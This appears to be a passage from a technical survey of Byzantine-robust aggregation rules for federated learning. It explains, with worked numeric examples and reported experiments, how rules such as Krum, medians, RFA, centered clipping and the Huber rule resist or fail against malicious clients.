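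More parameters make the condition harder to meet. If the noise per parameter stays the same, increasing the number of parameters from 100 to a million makes the total noise 100 times larger. The gradient also gets longer if the new parameters matter, but parameters with almost no gradient add only noise.

The condition also gets harder to meet as training converges, because the gradient vanishes near an optimum while the noise usually remains. On the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the gradient is $w-1$, so with noise of 0.26 and one attacker in ten, the condition holds only while $w$ is more than about 1.24 from its best value. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradients converge to zero if the condition holds everywhere, under standard assumptions about the loss and step sizes. Because the condition usually fails near an optimum, they interpret their result to mean that training reaches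 a region where the gradient's norm is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

### The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values from each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both rules against Byzantine clients that know the data and the algorithm and can collude.

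In the ten-client example, the middle two values are 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trimmed mean discards 0.6 and 1000 and averages the other eight values, which also gives 1.05. Whatever the attacker sends, both results stay between 0.95 and 1.05, whereas clipping at length 2 allowed anything from 0.7 to 1.1.

The trimmed mean needs a $\beta$ at least as large as the fraction of attackers. Suppose the client that sent 1.4 also turns Byzantine and sends 1000. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the two false values remains after trimming and the result is about 126, while the median is still 1.05. But setting $\beta$ much too high discards useful data and weakens the guarantee.

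Yin and colleagues compared the rules' accuracy with the best that any method could achieve. Suppose each of $n$ clients holds $m$ examples from the same distribution, and a fraction $\delta$ of the clients are Byzantine. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

when the loss is strongly convex. The attackers cause the first term, and the second is the ordinary sampling error of the pooled data. The trimmed mean achieves this rate if extreme gradient values are rare enough. The median needs a weaker assumption, that the gradients are not too skewed, but its error has an extra term of order $1/m$.

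The extra term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging many examples makes the distribution of a client's gradient nearly symmetric, so the gap shrinks as $m$ grows. With 100 clients that hold 10,000 examples each, $1/m$ is 0.0001 and the ordinary sampling term is 0.001, so the skew hardly matters. With 1,000 clients that hold ten examples each, $1/m$ is 0.1 and the sampling term is 0.01. A federation of phones looks more like the second case, so the trimmed mean suits it better.

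Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits with a mild attack. Byzantine clients replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$ and then computed their gradients correctly. The test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model and clients | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
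| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

For the convolutional network, the median recovered only about 60% of the lost accuracy. Another experiment used a single round of communication. Ten clients each trained a logistic regression model to completion, and the server took the coordinate-wise median of the models. When one client had random labels, averaging reached 83.7% accuracy and the median reached 89.0%. Averaging without an attack reached 91.8%.

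Coordinate-wise rules handle each parameter separately, which is fast but doesn't account for how the errors add up. Suppose the ten-client example repeats in each of a million parameters, with independent honest noise, and the attacker sends 1000 every time. The median is then too high by about 0.05 in every parameter, which adds up to an error vector of length 50. Along that direction, the honest vectors differ from one another by only about 0.26. A shift of 50 is therefore implausible, but a rule can detect this only if it compares whole vectors.

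*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) quantifies this loss. If the noise is assumed only to have bounded variance in every direction, the coordinate-wise rules can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$, where $\sigma$ now bounds the standard deviation of the noise in any single direction. The best possible rate is $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, so for a million parameters the gap is a factor of 1,000. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also calls the dependence on dimension suboptimal, but recommends the two rules as simple, fast and still good when there are few parameters.

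Differences between clients' data can make a robust rule fail even without an attacker. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because each has data that affects a different parameter. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so training stops even though every client reports a nonzero gradient. Some servers therefore mix updates from different clients before applying a robust rule.

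### The geometric median and Robust Federated Aggregation

The geometric median extends the ordinary median to whole vectors. It is the point $z$ with the smallest weighted total distance to the clients' vectors:

$$\min_z \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k\,\| z - w_k \|.$$

The mean minimizes squared distances, but here the distances are not squared, so each client pulls $z$ with a force equal to its weight $\alpha_k$, however far away it is. Attackers can't drag $z$ arbitrarily far unless they hold at least half the total weight. For the three unlike clients above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean.

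In the ten-client example, every point from 1.0 to 1.1 is a geometric median, because five clients sent values of at most 1.0 and five sent values of at least 1.1. Taking the midpoint gives 1.05 again. When the vectors don't all lie on one line, the geometric median is unique.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a method called Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA) around this rule. They wanted it to work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum or average of the clients' messages. The server therefore can't compute the distances between individual clients' messages that Krum requires.

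RFA gets round this by computing the geometric median as a series of weighted averages. At the solution, the pulls cancel:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,\frac{z-w_k}{\|z-w_k\|} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k w_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\|z-w_k\|}.$$

The weights $\beta_k$ depend on $z$, which is not yet known, so the server starts with a guess and repeats the calculation. In each pass, the server sends out its current $z$, each client measures the distance from $z$ to its own model and computes its weight, and the secure protocol returns the new weighted average. This is a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. RFA replaces any distance below a tiny value $\nu$ with $\nu$, so no client divides by a number close to zero.

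In the ten-client example, the first three passes start from the plain mean of 100.9 and give 13.2, 2.4 and 1.2. The attacker's weight in the first pass is about a ninth of an honest client's, because the attacker's value is nine times as far from 100.9. As $z$ gets closer to the honest values, their weights grow and the attacker's barely changes. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes were usually enough. They allowed three per round, so RFA needed about three times as much communication as FedAvg.

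The geometric median also comes with a guarantee on distance. If corrupted clients hold a fraction $\theta$ of the weight, the result is within

$$2\,\frac{1-\theta}{1-2\theta}\,\max_{k\ \text{honest}} \|w_k - z_0\|$$

of any chosen point $z_0$. In the ten-client example, with $z_0$ at the honest mean, this bound is 0.9. The actual error is at most 0.1.

Pillutla and colleagues analysed and tested RFA against clients that send false models, but not against fully Byzantine ones. They assumed that a corrupted client may choose any model but keeps to it in every pass and computes its weight correctly. If the attacker in the example reported a weight of 1 in the first pass instead of its true weight of about 0.001, the result would be about 917 rather than 13.2. Secure aggregation hides individual weights, so the server couldn't detect the false one. A server that receives the individual models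 can avoid this problem by computing the weights itself.

"Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning" tested RFA on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on lines from 628 roles in Shakespeare's plays, with each writer or role as a client. In the harshest test, corrupted clients held 25% of the data and chose their models so that the average became the negative of what it would have been without the corruption. FedAvg diverged on both tasks, while RFA converged on both.

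The benefits were smaller when the corrupted clients trained honestly on bad data, such as negative images or reversed text. RFA was more robust than FedAvg with a linear character classifier, but FedAvg did better with a convolutional network. The two were equally accurate on the Shakespeare dataset. The geometric median seems to help most against false models that are far from the honest ones.

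With 25% corruption, a few RFA runs diverged when the server sampled only 10 or 50 clients per round. If a quarter of all clients are corrupt, a random group of ten has at least five corrupt members about 8% of the time, so over a long run the guarantee will fail in many rounds. The convergence proof for RFA, which covers least-squares problems with identically distributed data, avoids this by assuming large groups. In one example with 25% corruption and about three million rounds, the proof requires around 700 clients per round.

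### Inner-product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* warns that a result close to the honest mean can still point the wrong way, and this applies to all of these rules. In an example from Xie and colleagues, three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is within the honest range and only 0.2 from the honest mean. But it has the opposite sign from that mean, so the server's step increases the loss.

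The trimmed mean fails in the same way. To allow for two attackers, it has to discard two values at each end, which again leaves −0.1. The geometric median gives −0.1 too, since in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

The attack works because honest gradients are noisy. If the attackers all send values below the honest ones, they push the median down to one of the lower honest values, which may be negative even when the true gradient is positive. Xie and colleagues prove that when honest clients outnumber attackers by one, attackers can make the median's inner product with the true gradient negative whenever every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the least noise in any coordinate. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, this limit is $0.29\sigma$. The noise usually persists as the gradient shrinks during training, so the gradient eventually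 falls below the limit.

The more attackers there are, the further they can shift the median. If the noise is normally distributed, 12 attackers among 25 clients can lower the median by about $1.67\sigma$ on average, because the median is then the smallest of the 13 honest values. Three attackers can lower it by only about $0.17\sigma$.

Krum ignores values far from the rest, so the attackers instead send identical small values with the wrong sign. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with mean 0.217, and three attackers all send −0.1. With nine clients and $f = 3$, each score covers four neighbours. Each attacker has two copies of its own value at distance zero, and its other two neighbours are the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the client that sent 0, so Krum returns −0.1.

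Xie and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each using batches of 50 images. They used 12 attackers against the median and averaged each result over ten runs. After a period of normal training, the attackers began sending $-\epsilon$ times the average honest gradient. The median failed at $\epsilon = 10$ and even at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and training stalled at $\epsilon = 0$. The median withstood attackers who sent ten times the honest average with the correct sign.

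The experiment on Krum used 11 attackers. Krum failed at small values of $\epsilon$ and at $\epsilon = 1$, but withstood $\epsilon = 10$. The paper's theorem for Krum guarantees that the attack succeeds at $\epsilon = 0.1$ only if there are more than 884 honest clients and their gradients meet some conditions. In the experiment, the attack succeeded with 14 honest clients, so the theorem seems to understate Krum's weakness.

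These results help explain why the rules looked better in earlier tests. Xie and colleagues suggest that the label flipping in Yin and colleagues' experiments probably put false gradients on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancelled out. An earlier test of Krum used reversed gradients, but scaled them up so much that Krum could easily reject them. But Xie and colleagues used the largest number of attackers that each rule allows, so their tests are weaker evidence about a federation with only a few attackers.

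### Larger batches and averages of several updates

The definition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience already requires a positive inner product with the true gradient. The attack on Krum doesn't contradict Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, because it works where the theorem's noise condition fails. Xie and colleagues accept the earlier proofs, but propose that a rule should count as robust only if its expected inner product with the true gradient is never negative.

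That may be stricter than necessary, since a wrong step near the optimum need not ruin the model. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and the three honest gradients are always $w-1$ plus −0.2, 0 and 0.2. At $w = 1.1$, they match the median example above. Two attackers who always send very low values turn the median into $w - 1.2$, so the model moves up to 1.2 and stops. At that distance from the best value, the true gradient is large enough to offset the attack. Yin and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses similarly limits the final distance from the best model without requiring every step to point the right way. Neural networks don't have this protection in general, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that noise can overwhelm the gradient long before the model is good.

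Making the batch 100 times as large cuts the noise to a tenth, so in this example the model would stop at 1.02 instead of 1.2. But as training converges, keeping the same ratio of noise to gradient requires 100 times as many examples each time the gradient shrinks tenfold, and clients may not have that many. In the RFA experiments, half of the writers had about 160 training images or fewer. Larger batches also don't help with differences between the clients' data.

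Krum normally keeps only one update, so another way to reduce noise is to select several and average them. Blanchard and colleagues proposed m-Krum, which chooses a vector with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has $m$ vectors to average. It requires $n - m > 2f + 2$, so $m$ can be as high as five in the ten-client example. With $m = 5$, the server selects 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose average is 1.0.

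Averaging helps less when there are many attackers. In the nine-client attack on Krum, no value of $m$ satisfies the condition. A common variant, multi-Krum, chooses one vector with Krum and averages the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including itself. Here it would average the three false values with 0, 0.02 and 0.14, which gives about −0.023. The error is smaller than Krum's, but the sign is still wrong.

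### ArKrum

Krum and multi-Krum require $f$ as an input, but a real server rarely knows it. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, proposed ArKrum, a variant that estimates $f$ from the messages. For each client, the server sorts the distances to the other updates and removes extreme ones, using the median distance as a reference. It then looks for a jump in the remaining distances and treats the updates beyond the jump as Byzantine. Finally, it averages the updates closest to the one with the lowest Krum score, as in multi-Krum. The filter for extreme distances was added because an earlier version tended to underestimate $f$ when some updates were extreme.

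Yang and Imam tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, which is the most Krum can tolerate. They trained for 200 rounds on handwritten digits and on tweets labelled as positive or negative, with both similar and dissimilar data across clients. In one attack, Byzantine clients sent large random vectors, and in another they added smaller random noise to their updates. ArKrum was about as accurate and stable as multi-Krum, which was given the true $f$, and both did better than Krum and the plain mean. Krum became less accurate when the clients had dissimilar data, probably because a single client's update represented the others poorly.

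Every version of Krum failed on both datasets when the 48 clients flipped their labels. The false updates were close to the honest ones and could cluster together, so Krum gave them low scores. The plain mean also failed in most of these tests, though it still worked on the digits when the clients had dissimilar data.

ArKrum removes the need to know $f$, the number of Byzantine clients, but it still relies on closeness between updates as a sign that they are honest. Yang and Imam left stealthy and coordinated attacks for future work. Inner-product manipulation would probably succeed against ArKrum, since identical false updates are at zero distance from each other and small ones can stay close to the honest updates.

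## Centered clipping and the Huber rule: capping each client's influence

Centered clipping uses every client's message but shortens any that lies far from a reference point, whereas Krum and the medians resist distant messages by ignoring much of what honest clients send. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed centered clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, together with client momentum, a defence against attackers who repeat small errors round after round. They analysed and tested both against Byzantine clients that can see all the honest clients' computations.

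### Clipping around a moving centre

The server keeps a centre $v$ and a radius $\tau$. It measures how far each message $x_i$ lies from the centre, shortens that offset to length $\tau$ if it is longer, and moves the centre by the average of the results:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

The server can repeat this step several times in a round, but by default it takes one step, starting from the previous round's result. That result is usually a better reference point than zero, which ordinary clipping uses, because honest messages tend to change slowly between rounds.

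Suppose the centre starts at 0 in the ten-client example, with $\tau = 0.5$. All ten values are more than 0.5 away, so each contributes 0.5 and the centre moves to 0.5. It then moves to 0.9, 1.04 and 1.054 before settling at 1.056, where the attacker's pull of 0.5 balances the combined pull of the nine honest clients. The attacker gets the same result by sending 10 instead of 1000, and if it sends −1000 the centre settles at 0.944. As long as every honest message is within the radius, $f$ attackers can shift the final result by at most $f\tau/(n-f)$.

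The starting point matters because one client can move the centre by at most $\tau/n$ per step, and all clients together by at most $\tau$. If the server started from the plain mean of 100.9, the centre would move down by 0.4 per step and take about 250 steps to reach the honest values.

Karimireddy and colleagues also wanted a rule that works when nobody attacks. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send −1 or 1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, but the median and Krum must return −1 or 1, however many clients there are. Centered clipping with a centre of 0 and a radius of 1 returns the ordinary average. In a test without attackers, 16 clients computed gradients from one handwritten digit at a time, and each digit class was half as common as the one before. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits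 and reached 75% accuracy, the share of the data those digits made up. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy.

The guarantee for centered clipping covers up to 10% Byzantine clients. Let $\rho^2$ be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest messages. With a suitable radius, the result after $l$ steps satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_l - \bar{x}\|^2 \;\le\; 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v_0 - \bar{x}\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

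where $\bar{x}$ is the honest mean. The first term comes from a bad starting point and fades with more steps, though only by 3% per step at $\delta = 0.1$. The second term remains. In the ten-client example $\rho^2$ is about 0.15, so the bound allows an error of about 7.7, compared with the actual error of 0.056 at $\tau = 0.5$. Karimireddy and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, but they prove that no rule can avoid an error of order $\delta\rho^2$.

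The radius in the proof is proportional to $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ when the centre is already close. With fewer attackers the server can use a larger radius, and with none the radius is infinite and the rule becomes the plain mean. In practice the server knows neither $\rho$ nor $\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy hardly changed. But the false messages in their tests were no larger than honest ones, so a radius of 1000 probably clipped nothing. The tests therefore give little guidance on choosing a radius against very large messages.

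### Small errors hidden in honest noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't need large messages, because it shifts every parameter only slightly. The attackers first train honestly on their own data. From the results, they estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across clients, without seeing anyone else's messages. Then they all send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough to stay within the range where honest values normally fall.

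The attackers choose the largest $z$ for which they still expect a few honest clients to be even further out. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two such honest clients would give them a majority of 26 and control of the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate that $z$ can be about 1.75 in this case.

A shift of this size is ordinary in one parameter but harmful in all of them at once. When Baruch and colleagues moved every client's parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10.

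They then let a fifth of the clients shift their parameters by one standard deviation on CIFAR-10 and tested several aggregation rules. One was Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of messages and then takes their trimmed mean. Compared with training without an attack, accuracy fell by the following proportions.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
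| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain mean did best because it diluted the false values. If 24% of clients shift a parameter by $1.5\sigma$, the mean moves by only $0.36\sigma$, while Krum may select a false vector and apply the full shift. The mean is still unreliable, because a single attacker could move it much further by sending an enormous message.

An even smaller shift, at most $0.2\sigma$, was enough for a backdoor. With 24% of clients corrupt, the attackers trained the CIFAR-10 model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. The backdoor worked on more than 80% of such images under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, but on only 7.3% under the plain mean.

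### Why rules without memory fail

Noise from honest clients changes from round to round and mostly averages out, while the attackers push in the same direction every time. A server that processes each round separately can't detect this difference. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the problem affects every permutation-invariant method, meaning any method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' messages within each round. The mean, Krum and the medians are all permutation-invariant.

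The proof compares two situations that such a method cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 600 clients and the model has one parameter, $w$. In the first situation, every client is honest. Each client usually sends the gradient $w$, but with probability 1/60 it draws an unusual example and sends $w - 7.75$. The average gradient is $w - 0.129$, so the best model is 0.129. In the second situation, 60 of the clients are Byzantine, and the honest clients always send $w$, so the best model is 0. In each round, the Byzantine clients pick a random number with the same distribution as the count of unusual gradients in the first situation, about ten on average. That many of them send $w - 7.75$, and the other Byzantine clients send $w$.

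The messages are the same in both situations, apart from who sent them, so a permutation-invariant method gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one. In general, the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however long training lasts, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. This error is therefore larger when the loss is flatter.

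A server that kept records for each client could tell the two situations apart, because the unusual gradients would come from all 600 clients over time in the first and always from the same 60 in the second. Centered clipping on its own carries the previous result forward but keeps no record of individual clients, so the theorem applies to it too. It also lost a lot of accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

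### Client momentum

Client momentum supplies the missing memory. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each honest client sends a running average:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to past gradients, and the average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ of them. If the noise is independent from one gradient to the next, averaging reduces its standard deviation to about 23% of the original at $\beta = 0.9$ and 7% at $\beta = 0.99$. A constant false shift doesn't shrink, so an attacker who adds 1.5 standard deviations of the original noise ends up 6.5 of the reduced standard deviations from the honest mean at $\beta = 0.9$, and 21 at $\beta = 0.99$. The attacker can still hide by using a smaller shift, but that does less damage.

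The server doesn't have to keep any records itself. It applies a robust rule to the running averages, and a Byzantine client may still send anything. For honest clients with identical data distributions, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the true gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}.$$

This goes to zero as training continues, which no permutation-invariant method can guarantee. But if ten of 100 clients are Byzantine, reaching the same accuracy still takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would without attackers, ignoring constants. The theory also calls for smaller steps and a larger $\beta$ as the share of attackers grows. The steps must be small because a running average contains gradients from older versions of the model.

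Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum with 25 clients training a ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. Five clients were Byzantine in most tests. The test of inner product manipulation had 11, or 44%, far above the 10% that the proof covers. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centered clipping did best in almost all tests, and under the two attacks that hide in noise it nearly matched training without attackers.

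Like larger batches, momentum reduces noise but not heterogeneity. It also works less well if the Byzantine clients change over time. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes momentum as the leading approach but notes that a client's earlier false computations can still affect its messages after it becomes honest. At $\beta = 0.99$, the weight of an old error takes about 69 rounds to halve. If attackers can change identity in every round, the impossibility result applies to all methods. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent this.

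### The Huber rule

Centered clipping specifies a series of steps, while the Huber rule specifies a loss for the server to minimise. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, replace the squared distance that the plain mean minimises with the Huber loss, a standard function in robust statistics:

$$\phi(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } u \le \tau, \\ \tau u - \tfrac12 \tau^2 & \text{if } u > \tau. \end{cases}$$

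The server chooses the vector $z$ that minimises $\sum_i m_i\,\phi(\|z - x_i\|)$, where $m_i$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds. A message within $\tau$ of the result pulls on it with a force proportional to its distance, and a message farther away pulls with a constant force. The rule therefore becomes the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the geometric median as $\tau$ approaches zero. In the ten-client example with equal weights, it returns 1.05 at $\tau = 0.1$, 1.056 at $\tau = 0.5$, 12.1 at $\tau = 100$ and 100.9 once $\tau$ exceeds 899.1. RSA gave the same results for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.5, because its absolute-value penalty combined with a quadratic client loss produces the Huber loss.

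To find the minimum, Zhao and colleagues adapt the repeated weighted averages that RFA uses for the geometric median. When clients have equal amounts of data, a message gets weight 1 if it is within $\tau$ of the current estimate, and otherwise $\tau$ divided by its distance. If we start from the plain mean with $\tau = 0.5$, the first three estimates are the same as RFA's, and the next two are 1.06 and 1.056. Five passes are enough here because a distant estimate can move a long way in one pass. Zhao and colleagues note that such algorithms are fast in almost all practical cases, but that theory doesn't guarantee fast convergence in general.

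Their analysis covers Byzantine clients. Suppose each of $n$ clients holds $m$ examples from the same distribution, the gradients have few extreme values, and the loss is strongly convex. With $d$ parameters, the final distance from the best model is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m\,(1-2\delta)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\right),$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a fixed number of parameters and a small share of attackers, this matches the lower limit from Yin and colleagues, as the trimmed mean does. Unlike the trimmed mean, the Huber rule doesn't need an estimate of how many clients are Byzantine, as long as fewer than half are. Its threshold should be of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, which doesn't depend on the number of attackers. The server still needs an estimate of the noise, since the theorem doesn't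 supply the constants.

When clients have different amounts of data, Zhao and colleagues give each client its own threshold,

$$\tau_i = \tau_0 + \frac{M}{\sqrt{m_i}},$$

where $M$ depends on the noise and the number of parameters. A client with many examples gets a smaller threshold because its gradient should be more accurate, so a large distance is more suspicious. However, the limit on a client's total pull is $m_i\tau_i$, which still increases with the amount of data it reports. The guarantee defines $\delta$ as the larger of the Byzantine share of clients and the Byzantine share of data. A client that falsely claims a huge dataset could therefore undermine it.

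Another theorem allows moderate heterogeneity but adds two error terms that grow with the differences between clients. The term due to attackers also grows with the number of parameters, and it doesn't shrink when each client collects more examples.

### One rule in two forms

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that centered clipping and the Huber rule are equivalent. With equal weights, the gradient of the total Huber loss is zero when

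$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right) = 0.$$

The centre in centered clipping stops moving under this same condition. With the same fixed radius, both methods therefore end at the same point, which is 1.056 in the ten-client example. A server that takes only one clipping step per round may still be some way from that point.

Their first theorem also shows that both rules are (f, κ)-robust with a breakdown point of one half. Karimireddy and colleagues had left the true breakdown point open. The coefficient and radius are

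$$\kappa = \frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\Big(\|v - \bar{x}\|^2 + V\Big),$$

where $V$ is the average squared distance of the honest messages from their mean. The proved coefficient rises steeply with the share of attackers, far above the smallest value that any rule could have.

| Share of attackers, $\delta$ | Proved κ | Smallest possible κ |
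|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 14.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 2.0 |

The radius has to shrink as the honest messages get closer together. With a fixed radius, as with ordinary clipping, no finite κ would be large enough. If all nine honest clients send exactly 1.0, the result converges to 1.0 with the theorem's radius, but to 1.056 with a fixed radius of 0.5. However, the theorem's formula for the radius uses the honest mean and spread. The server can't observe these, so it must estimate them from messages that include the attackers'.

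This radius also depends on $\delta$, unlike the threshold that Zhao and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues show that the server can overestimate the number of attackers, as long as its estimate stays below half of the clients, but the guaranteed error then increases. They warn that an underestimate could make training diverge.

### The error that distant messages leave

A limit on the attackers' pull doesn't remove it. In a second theorem, Wang and colleagues calculate the error that remains when $\delta n$ messages lie far outside the honest group:

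$$\|v - \bar{x}\|^2 = \frac{\delta\Delta^2}{1-(1+\Delta^2)\,\delta}\;V.$$

The number $\Delta$ measures how well the attackers coordinate. It is 1 if all their messages lie in the same direction from the result and 0 if their pulls on it cancel. The formula holds when $\delta$ is small enough that the rule doesn't clip any honest message.

In the ten-client example, $\delta = 0.1$, $\Delta = 1$ and $V$ is about 0.067. The theorem's radius is about 0.82, so the attacker moves the result to $1 + 0.82/9$, or 1.091. The formula gives the same error of 0.091, which is the square root of $0.1/0.8 \times 0.067$, or about 0.0083. The honest value furthest from this result is 0.6, which is well within the radius. If the honest values were twice as spread out, the error would double to 0.18. With the original spread but a fifth of the clients Byzantine, it would be about 0.15.

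The Huber rule can fail even from a good starting point. Wang and colleagues simulated ten honest clients with points scattered around (0, 0) and nine Byzantine clients with points near (10, 10). They started the rule exactly at the honest clients' mean, but its estimate moved away and settled elsewhere.

Every rule risks an error at least this large in some situation. When $\Delta = 1$, the factor in front of $V$ is $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or $f/(n-2f)$, which is the smallest possible κ. The Huber rule's weakness is that it makes this error even when the false messages are easy to spot. A server could drop the value 1000 and return 1.0, which is the idea behind the truncated loss that Wang and colleagues propose instead.

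The error matters when it is large relative to the honest gradient. Suppose a quarter of the clients are Byzantine and all push in the direction opposite the honest mean. The formula gives an error of $\sqrt{V/2}$, so the aggregate points the wrong way if the honest spread $\sqrt{V}$ is more than about 1.4 times the length of the honest mean. This can easily happen when clients have very different data or, as with the other robust rules, late in training.

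Wang and colleagues tested the Huber rule with client momentum on handwritten digits. They sorted half the data by label before distributing it to 20 clients, five to seven of them Byzantine. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. Under a "bit-flipping" attack it was 9.8%, no better than guessing. Under their version of inner product manipulation, in which the false messages together were three times as large as the honest ones combined, average accuracy ranged from 32% to 81%.

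The error formula doesn't fully explain the Huber rule's results on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. The formula predicts that more attackers do more damage, but under inner product manipulation the rule's accuracy rose from 11.3% with two attackers to 35.8% with three and 42.2% with four. Each false message was about 35 times as long as the honest mean with two attackers, but only about 16 times as long with four. That difference shouldn't matter once the rule has converged, because both lengths are probably far beyond the radius. But the rule ran for only ten passes per round, so it may not have converged.

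### When updates arrive at different times

So far the server has waited for every client before combining their messages. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the new model back to that client. Slow clients no longer hold up fast ones, but a Byzantine client can flood the server with updates. Limiting the size of each message doesn't help much if that client can send a thousand of them while an honest client sends one.

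Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, add a limit on each client's total weight. In their method, Throttle, a client's first gradient in a round has weight $1/n$, and its later ones have weights $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on, with $q$ greater than 1. The total weight of one client in a round therefore stays below

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

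The limit can be loose. With 25 clients and $q = 1.5$, a flooding client can reach a total weight of 2.04, which is 51 times the weight of a single first gradient. Raising $q$ to 26 lowers the limit to 0.08, only twice a first gradient's weight, but it also leaves fast honest clients little extra to contribute.

Centered clipping suits this setting because, once the centre and radius are fixed, each client contributes a separate term to the sum. The server can therefore clip and apply each message as it arrives, whereas Krum and the medians need all the messages at once. Throttle sets the centre from the first gradients of the previous round and applies centered clipping to each client's first gradient in the new round. It clips later gradients by their ordinary length.

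A round ends when the server has heard from every client. The server then discards any unfinished calculations and restarts every client from the same model. As described, this seems to let a Byzantine client stall training by staying silent, because the round would never end and the weights of the honest clients' repeated gradients would shrink towards zero.

Otsuka and colleagues prove convergence without assuming a limit on how many updates come from Byzantine clients. Part of the lasting error comes from noise, as in synchronous training without momentum. Another part is proportional to $f^2/(q-1)^2$, so it grows quickly as $q$ approaches 1, and it would remain even if honest gradients had no noise.

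The experiments with Throttle used handwritten digits and 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. In the flooding attacks, the Byzantine clients sent between a third and 94% of all updates, and Throttle was generally more accurate than the other asynchronous methods. In a separate least-squares problem without attackers, Throttle reached a lower error than ordinary asynchronous training for the same number of gradients, and limiting the fast clients allowed slightly larger steps.

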